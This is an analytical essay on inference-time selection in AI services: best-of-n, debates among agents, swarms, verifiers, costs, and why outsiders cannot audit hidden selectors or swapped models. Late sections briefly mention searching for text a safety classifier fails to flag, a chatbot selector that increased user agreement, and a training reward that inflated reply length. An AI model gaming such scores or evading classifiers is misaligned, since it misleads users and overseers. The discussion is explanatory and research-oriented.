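OpenAI's *Pricing* lists several models beside a Pro version. These are the prices per million output tokens:

| Model | Standard | Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $8 | $80 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | $10 | $120 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | $168 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | $15 | $180 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | $180 | 6 |

The last two rows suggest that the price ratio is not simply the number of parallel attempts. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the standard price doubled and the Pro price stayed the same, which halved the ratio. Unless OpenAI also halved the relative amount of computation, the ratio partly reflects commercial decisions. It can also understate the price difference for long conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro*, the Pro version has no discount for repeated input, so text that costs $0.50 per million tokens to reread with GPT-5.5 costs $30 with Pro.

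GPT-5.5 is the newest model with a separate Pro price. From GPT-5.6 on, Pro is a mode of the ordinary model, and OpenAI bills all the work behind the final answer at the model's standard rate per token. OpenAI says in its guide that Pro uses more tokens but doesn't give a typical multiple. Customers can measure the multiple by running the same prompts in both modes. In ChatGPT's usage-based pricing, OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Pro and $10 for GPT-6, but GPT-6 Pro runs on Astra and GPT-6 runs on Sol, so these are prices for different models.

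OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends Pro for difficult tasks where slightly better quality would materially affect the outcome, and the standard mode for "routine, latency-sensitive, or high-volume work". Customers who follow this advice will use Pro for a small share of their requests.

Customers can also pay for a larger model instead of more attempts. In the genomics test that The Decoder reported, Luna in Pro mode did about as well as Terra in standard mode. Terra's output costs ten times as much per token as Luna's, so Luna with Pro was cheaper if it used less than ten times as many tokens. Terra with Pro roughly matched standard Sol, but Sol's output costs only 1.7 times as much per token as Terra's. A mode that runs several complete attempts would probably use more than 1.7 times as many tokens, so Sol would be cheaper. Selection is therefore most attractive when the next larger model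 is much more expensive.

### What a team of agents costs

When agents discuss a problem, each one writes its own messages and also reads everyone else's. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers would use the same number of tokens as one debate:

$$k=KT+(T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

Here $K$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $r$ is the answer's share of the combined length of prompt and answer. For five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, $k=10+20\times0.5=20$. The agents write only ten answers, and the remaining tokens are prompts and messages they read. Input is usually cheaper than output, so this would cost somewhat less than 20 separate answers. If every agent rereads the whole discussion each round, the total grows with the square of the number of rounds.

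The measured ratio of multi-agent to single-agent token use varies widely. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with a team in which a planner divides the question, workers answer the parts in order, and a last agent combines the results. The single agent and the team each had a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens. Averaged over the questions, the team used twice as many reasoning tokens as the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 5% more with the open model Qwen3. The difference can be larger without a shared limit. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many.

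### One agent against several on the same budget

Tran and Kiela at Stanford tested whether teams of agents do better because of their organisation or because they use more computation. They gave four models questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and compared a single agent with five kinds of team. Two kinds are close to the systems described earlier. In a debate, two agents answer and criticise each other. In an "ensemble", as Tran and Kiela call it, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer, which is a form of best-of-n. The table gives average accuracy across the models and two sets of questions.

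| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. At 1,000 tokens, selection did badly, probably because each worker's share of the budget was too small to finish its reasoning, and a judge can't pick a correct answer that no worker produced. The single agent stopped improving well before 10,000 tokens, so dividing a budget of that size did little harm, but selection still brought no average gain.

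Their theoretical argument is that the messages $M$ between agents are computed from the context $C$, so they cannot contain more information about the right answer $Y$ than the context does:

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C)$$

This guarantees an advantage only to an agent that makes perfect use of its context. Tran and Kiela therefore tested damaged contexts. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens had a similar effect. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences never gave the team a clear lead. Few customers send text in which most words are wrong, so the exception is narrow, although a long, messy record might cause similar trouble. The study covers only text questions, without tools or tests.

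Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine earlier studies found a similar pattern. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten one answer from a single model. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model could sample several answers. In data from one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The vote used the same answers the debate started from, so the discussion added computation and lowered accuracy.

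A simple model explains how that can happen. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability $\tau_{w}$ and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $\tau_{r}$. Discussion then lowers the agents' average accuracy whenever it starts above

$$p^\star=\frac{\tau_{w}}{\tau_{w}+\tau_{r}}$$

If discussion corrects 20% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, it lowers overall accuracy when more than two-thirds of the agents start out right.

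Extra computation improves results much more when something can check the candidates. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) tests methods for working out a hidden program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A direct answer passed 14.6% of the time. With 40 candidates, the pass rate was 25.5% for voting, 40.3% for best-of-n, and 63.7% for an agent that revised its program after feedback. Voting did poorly because the correct program was often not the most frequent one. The last three methods used the same number of candidates but not necessarily the same number of tokens, since prompts that contain feedback tend to be longer.

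### Stopping once the answer is clear

Voting among 64 samples uses all 64 on every question, even when the first ten have settled the answer. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Improving LLMs*, had the coding agent Claude Code write a better rule for dividing up the computation. Each candidate rule determined when to start a new line of reasoning, continue one, look at its current answer, drop it or stop altogether. The researchers first stored 128 samples of reasoning for each problem, cut into short sections, so they could test any rule on the stored text without calling the model again. The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

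The resulting system, AutoTTS, used 69.5% fewer tokens than the 64-sample vote at nearly the same average accuracy (45.3% against 45.2%). The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* explains that the rule opens new lines of reasoning when confidence is barely changing and gives more computation to lines that agree with the current majority. The rule relies only on agreement among samples, so it needs no reward model.

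Even after this large saving, the method still uses the equivalent of about 20 full samples per question. With the smallest model, the 64-sample vote took around 900,000 tokens per problem on the held-out test contests. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on competition mathematics, where it is easy to tell whether two answers agree.

### The dispute over swarms

In September 2026 OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents had worked together for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. If all of them ran throughout, that equals about 100 years of work by one agent. Whether such runs become common depends on how much an additional agent contributes when about a thousand are already running.

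The futurist Ramez Naam thinks adding agents does very little to help a system solve harder problems. He accepts that many agents finish separate jobs sooner, but argues that on hard problems the gains shrink quickly and may stop. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. Naam finds that the clearest experiments with large teams show logarithmic growth or worse. By contrast, Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper on self-improving AI that doubling research labour makes software progress 2.6 times as fast.

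One of Naam's examples is OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew by only 60%. This is weak evidence about swarms, because staff may have used the tokens for many things besides experiments. Naam also says there is less data than one would like.

Others see swarms of agents as a new way to turn computation into better results, as long reasoning was in 2024. *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls them an important new direction for scaling. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages, which earlier teams of agents lacked. It also describes a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat single agents that had ample time and resources. Only the team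 completed one of the tasks. The teams' advantage was greatest on long tasks where progress could be checked along the way.

Other evidence in the same article supports Naam's view. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty in two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well on Navier–Stokes, and he gave the swarm less than 10% of the credit.

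The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much more computation a swarm of agents uses to finish a task faster. If $N$ agents finish a task $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one, they use $N^{1-\lambda}$ times as much computation in total. Ord puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a hundred agents would be 10 to 25 times as fast as one and use 4 to 10 times as much computation.

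Only some of that extra work is selection. The computation counts towards selection when several agents attempt the same part of a program, or when one agent can reject another's work. If ten agents each write a different part, they are dividing the labour, and there are no candidates to choose among.

### Paying for selection once, in training

A developer can also train the policy to write what best-of-n would have returned. For each training prompt the developer draws $n$ answers, keeps the one with the highest score, and makes it more likely:

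$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^{(n)}(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The deployed model then generates one answer per request. With 100,000 training prompts and 16 answers to each, the developer generates 1.6 million answers. Best-of-16 in deployment would need 15 extra answers per request, so it would generate that many extra answers after about 107,000 requests. ChatGPT would receive that many requests in about a minute if each of its 1.2 billion weekly users sent one message a week. The training updates take additional compute, but for a popular product the total is still less than best-of-16 in deployment would use.

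In 2023, Meta used its largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, to generate answers and a separate reward model to pick the best ones. It trained both that model and the smaller ones on the selected answers, so it didn't have to repeat the selection for each model.

BOND, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, reduces the compute this process needs by repeating a small step. Each round trains the policy to imitate the better of two drafts, and the next round starts from the resulting policy. If the imitation were perfect, two rounds would give the distribution of best-of-4, since $(F^2)^2=F^4$, and ten rounds would give that of best-of-1,024, though no round draws more than two answers per prompt. In practice the match is only approximate. The researchers reported better results on several benchmarks than with other reinforcement learning methods, and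 Google later used an improved version to train its open Gemma 3 models. BoNBoN, another method from 2024, learns from the worst of the $n$ drafts as well as the best.

This works well for a reward model, because it applies much the same criteria to every request and a policy can learn them, along with the reward model's mistakes. It cannot fully replace a test suite or a proof checker. When a harness runs a project's tests on a new patch, the result provides information about that patch that the policy did not have. Training can still reduce how often the first attempt fails. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", but does not explain how.

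Some researchers train the model during the request instead. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy than voting among up to 64 samples, with far fewer tokens, on two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. However, the training must be repeated for every question, and token counts do not include the computation used to update the weights.

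### Share of requests and share of computation

Suppose a fraction $f$ of requests use $m$ times the tokens of a single pass, and all requests would otherwise cost the same. The extra work then makes up this share of all inference:

$$s=\frac{f(m-1)}{1+f(m-1)}$$

| Invented case | Share of requests, $f$ | Multiple, $m$ | Share of inference, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A premium mode with parallel attempts | 2% | 10 | 15% |
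| A short check by a small judge | 20% | 1.1 | 2% |
| A safety filter on everything | 100% | 1.2 | 17% |
| Very large searches | 0.01% | 10,000 | 50% |

The judge in the second row acts on ten times as many requests as the premium mode but uses about an eighth of the computation. In the last row, one request in 10,000 accounts for half of all computation. Counting how often an evaluator affects an answer can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about a company from measuring where its computation goes.

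The formula probably understates the share for premium modes, because people use them for hard questions that need long answers anyway. If those requests would cost $L$ times as much as an ordinary one even in a single pass, the share becomes

$$s=\frac{fL(m-1)}{1-f+fLm}$$

With $f=2\%$, $m=10$ and $L=5$, it rises from 15% to 45%.

The evaluator's share of inference depends on the system. Choosing among patches made up only 5.8% of CodeMonkeys' inference cost. DeepSeekMath-V2 runs 4,096 checks across its first 64 proofs of a hard problem, and checking may well take up most of its computation.

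### Forecasts, and what would change the share

Published forecasts usually cover inference as a whole. The consultancy Deloitte predicted in late 2025 that inference would take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from half the year before. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that agents and reasoning models needed easily 100 times as much computation as people had expected a year earlier. Both figures include long single passes, voting, search and checking, without separating them. If Deloitte's figure is right, selection would take 10% of all AI computing with the premium mode in the table, and just over 1% with the small judge.

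The forecasts about swarms concern what the agents achieve. Brown, for example, does not expect swarms to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon but does not rule out a threefold speedup. Neither these forecasts nor the two forecasts of inference separate out sampling and verification, so none of them gives a value for $f$ or $m$.

Cheaper tokens will raise the share only if customers respond by asking for more attempts, because a general price cut makes a single pass cheaper too. Large price gaps between models could have more effect. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna and $50 for Astra, so 100 drafts from Luna cost as much as one Astra answer of the same length. The 100 drafts may be the better purchase if a reliable test suite is available to check them, but with a weak judge they mostly add chances to pick a bad one. Better verifiers would therefore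 raise the share, as would longer agent tasks with checkable steps.

Early stopping, training on selected answers and stronger models all reduce the need for extra attempts. Their effect on total spending is less certain, since a company that makes each search 70% cheaper may run four times as many and so spend 20% more.

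## Why outsiders cannot see what runs behind an answer

Calculating selection's share of inference requires knowing how many requests go through an evaluator and how much extra computation each of those requests takes. Operators could get both numbers from their logs, but outsiders see only a prompt, an answer and sometimes a bill. Very different pipelines can produce the same answer and bill.

### What the interface leaves out

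*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes "commercial opaque" services, in which the user sends a task to one address and gets back only the final output. The patch for the calendar bug would look the same whether it was the policy's only draft or the best of eight.

A model's reasoning might hint at what ran behind its answer, but most developers withhold it. Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 generated about 25 hidden reasoning tokens for every token of its answer, so customers never saw about 96% of the output they paid for. Some providers show a short summary instead, but a summary that mentions comparing two approaches could describe either one long chain of reasoning or two separate attempts.

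Official descriptions also omit the selector. For example, OpenAI describes GPT-5 Pro as using "parallel test time compute", without mentioning a selector. Benchmark reports sometimes give more detail, but they describe set-ups that customers don't get, such as the one with a scoring model in Anthropic's Claude 4 footnote.

Products also change under the same name. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5 system card that its figures for live models such as o3 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they make public. All 13 publish a change log, but six disclose no protocol for versioning their models. An operator could add a selector one week and remove it the next without changing the product's name.

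Companies that build on someone else's model add evaluators of their own. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the index, say they lack information from these companies about how the models are used. Published code reveals some of these evaluators. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that Codex CLI was the only agent examined that uses a separate model, called Guardian, to check tool calls for safety. Most commercial harnesses are closed, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain similar models.

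### Time, tokens and repeated answers

Response time is only a partial clue to what runs behind an answer. In an example from *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026), a model answered a factual question in 2.1 seconds, while an agent that searched and reasoned in steps took 123.9 seconds to reach the same answer. But writing several drafts in parallel takes only about as long as writing the slowest one, so best-of-8 may add less delay than a longer chain of reasoning in a single pass.

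A reply that appears word by word as the model writes it is more informative. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) explains why Slingshot AI does not run best-of-n live in Ash, its mental health chatbot. Besides adding cost and delay, a selector needs complete drafts, so the system could not start replying until all of them were finished. An immediate start, as with ChatGPT's early replies, is therefore evidence against selection, although a gate may still be checking the text.

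Token counts show how much work a system did but not how it organised that work. A bill for 40,000 tokens could cover eight attempts of 5,000 tokens or one chain of 40,000. The count itself is also hard to check. When Sun and colleagues trained small networks to predict the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, fewer than 30% of the predictions came within 25% of the true length. *CoIn* (2025) reports catching inflated token counts up to 94.7% of the time, but relies on a trusted third-party auditor. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) needs only the prompt and the answer.

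These methods are designed to detect overcharging. Sun and colleagues also call for "call auditing", which would test whether the number and type of hidden model calls suit the task. That is closer to counting evaluators, but they propose it as a research goal and offer no working method. It would also rely on reported usage, which subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee may never see.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are the best signal in principle. Suppose the model's weights are public, so an auditor can generate single-pass answers for comparison, and the auditor has a reward model whose scores correlate at 0.3 with the operator's. If the scores are jointly normal and the operator runs best-of-4, the operator's answers will score on average $0.3\times1.03\approx0.31$ standard deviations above single-pass answers. The auditor would then need about 80 answers for an 80% chance of detecting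 the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the operator selects on only a tenth of requests, the average difference is a tenth as large and the auditor needs about 8,000 answers.

An auditor of a closed model has no outputs known to come from a single pass to compare its answers with. Any difference in the answers could also come from a system prompt, a sampling setting or further training, rather than from a reward model, verifier or judge.

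### Tests for a swapped model

Researchers have worked much more on the related problem of detecting whether a provider has secretly replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests for complete replacement, fine-tuning, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Such differences seem to be common. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

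Tests that compare the text of answers can wrongly flag honest providers, because a different system prompt changes the wording. *AgentProv* therefore compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, and its test detected the swap of one model version for another in all 630 pairs examined. Providers may also rewrite a model's responses, which can hide differences between models, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). The audit in that paper uses only summaries of the model's reasoning.

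A provider might substitute the cheaper model on only some requests, and no single response can reveal this. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be surprising from the advertised model at any sampling temperature. It reports that other tests, when adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation in settings, could not detect substitution on 10% of requests from a sample of 200. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models, and estimates the share of requests that a relay sends to a different model.

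That estimate is the closest equivalent to a rate of evaluator use. The researchers can make it because they can sample both models separately. To estimate how often a chat assistant selects among drafts, they would need answers from the same policy with and without the selector, and usually only the operator has both.

All these researchers were trying to identify the model, not to detect a judge or selector applied to its outputs. Some of their tests would probably miss best-of-$n$. The winning draft still comes from the advertised model, and selection makes any given draft at most $n$ times as likely, so the output need not look like another model's writing.

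### Why output alone cannot settle it

*BOND* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-n. If the imitation were perfect, its answers would have the same distribution as those from a system that runs best-of-n at inference, so any test an auditor ran on the answers would flag both systems equally often.

An imperfect match leaves some room for detection. Suppose the two systems differ by $D$ nats of KL divergence per answer. For any test on $m$ independent answers to a prompt,

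$$\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{live})-\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{imitation})\le\sqrt{\tfrac{mD}{2}}$$

With $D=0.001$ and 200 answers, the right-hand side is about 0.32. A test that wrongly flags 5% of the imitations can therefore catch at most 37% of the live systems.

In practice, a policy trained to imitate a selector can be a crude copy. Zhu and colleagues built a selector for the chatbot Ash that scores drafts by predicted user behaviour, including whether users come back, then trained policies to reproduce its choices. In simulated conversations, the selector made users agree with the chatbot more often, while the trained policies either made them agree less often or didn't change how often they agreed. One training method produced a policy that repeated a filler word. Someone with access to both the selector and these policies could easily tell them apart.

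An outsider sees only the deployed system, and this makes the argument stronger. Any distribution over answers can be written as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

In principle, then, for any pattern of answers, there is some policy that could produce it in single passes. So an auditor who finds that a service's answers are unusually good cannot rule out that the service simply has a better policy.

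The equation does not guarantee that a network of practical size could calculate those probabilities. Suppose a tester asks a system for a sentence that starts with a newly invented phrase and has a SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, beginning with six zeros. About one sentence in 17 million qualifies, and the only known way to find one is trial and error. A system that reliably succeeds must have run a search with a checker. This shows that the system can run such a search when asked, but not how often it does so for ordinary users.

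Knowing that the developer used best-of-n in training would also not show whether a selector runs behind an answer. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts training a policy to imitate best-of-n with training it specifically for live best-of-n, where the training objective is applied to the selected answer. One round of imitation can make the policy only as good as best-of-n from its starting point, so a developer who wants more has a reason to keep the selector running.

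### What companies have to disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known check on developers' openness, and its 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria also changed. Judging by their short definitions, none of the 100 indicators covers whether an evaluator acts on a model's outputs.

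One of the closest indicators covers the computation and time needed for a specified task on specified hardware, which only IBM and Writer disclose. Another covers whether users can see the intermediate tokens behind an answer. Companies scored an average of 75% on safeguards in deployed products but only 25% on usage data. Disclosures about safeguards may mention safety gates, but without usage data nobody can calculate how often those gates are used. The index also leaves out Microsoft, which declined to take part.

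The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Wan and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the full signatories, while Meta and DeepSeek had not signed. Under the code's *Model Documentation Form*, companies that build on a model should receive their part of the information without asking, but regulators receive theirs only on request. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but does not require publication.

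The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the law requires those companies to receive, including how the model interacts with software that is not part of it. This could cover an outside evaluator, but it seems intended to help companies connect the model to their products. Annex XI, which covers documentation for regulators, requires more for the most advanced models, including, where applicable, how a system's software components feed into one another. A regulator might learn from this that a selector exists, but not how many requests it handles.

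These duties also concern the model, but many evaluators are part of the product built around it. The European Commission says that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. A company that adds its own judge to another developer's model therefore does not have to describe that judge in the model's documentation.

### The case for secrecy

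Developers have good reasons to hide much of this, and Sun and colleagues give three. Raw reasoning is long, messy and sometimes wrong, so it could confuse users. It also reveals methods that competitors could copy and attackers could exploit. Finally, if users never see the internal steps, a developer can replace a model or tool without breaking its customers' software.

The risk of attack is the strongest reason to keep an evaluator's details secret. Someone who knows exactly how a safety classifier scores text can search for harmful text that it fails to flag. A published rubric could likewise help people write poor documents that a judge scores highly.

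A company could still say that it selects among drafts on, for example, 2% of requests. Competitors could use such a figure to estimate the company's costs, but a rounded figure would reveal little about how the selector works. Companies already disclose sensitive subjects in general terms. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their model weights from theft. These include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

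### What a good measurement would record

An operator could attach a short record to each sampled request. For the calendar bug, it might contain these invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluators and their roles | Test suite: loop; reward model: select |
| Candidates and rounds | 8 candidates, up to 3 rounds each |
| Effect on the output | The user received the fifth draft instead of the first |
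| Computation | 11 times a single pass |
| Used in training | Reward model: yes; this test suite: no |

The operator could then publish the share of requests that involve each role, with the typical number of candidates or rounds. Gates need a separate figure, because a filter that runs on every request would otherwise hide how rarely the system selects among candidates. The effect on the output also needs reporting, since a judge that nearly always approves the first draft changes little.

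A random sample of 10,000 requests would measure a 1% share of requests to within about 0.2 percentage points. It would contain only about one of the very large searches that make up one request in 10,000, even if those searches use half of all computation. A second sample, drawn in proportion to the computation each request uses, would capture them.

Model providers and the companies that build on their models would both have to keep records, because a provider often cannot tell which calls belong to the same selection. An independent auditor could check the records in confidence and publish only the totals.

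The last field records whether the evaluator was also used in training, which shows whether any form of the training reward still runs in deployment. It also matters because the same score can have different effects in training and deployment. When Zhu and colleagues used Ash's selection score as the reward in online reinforcement learning, the chatbot's average reply grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much substance. They concluded that a score can be safe for choosing among drafts but unsafe as a training reward.
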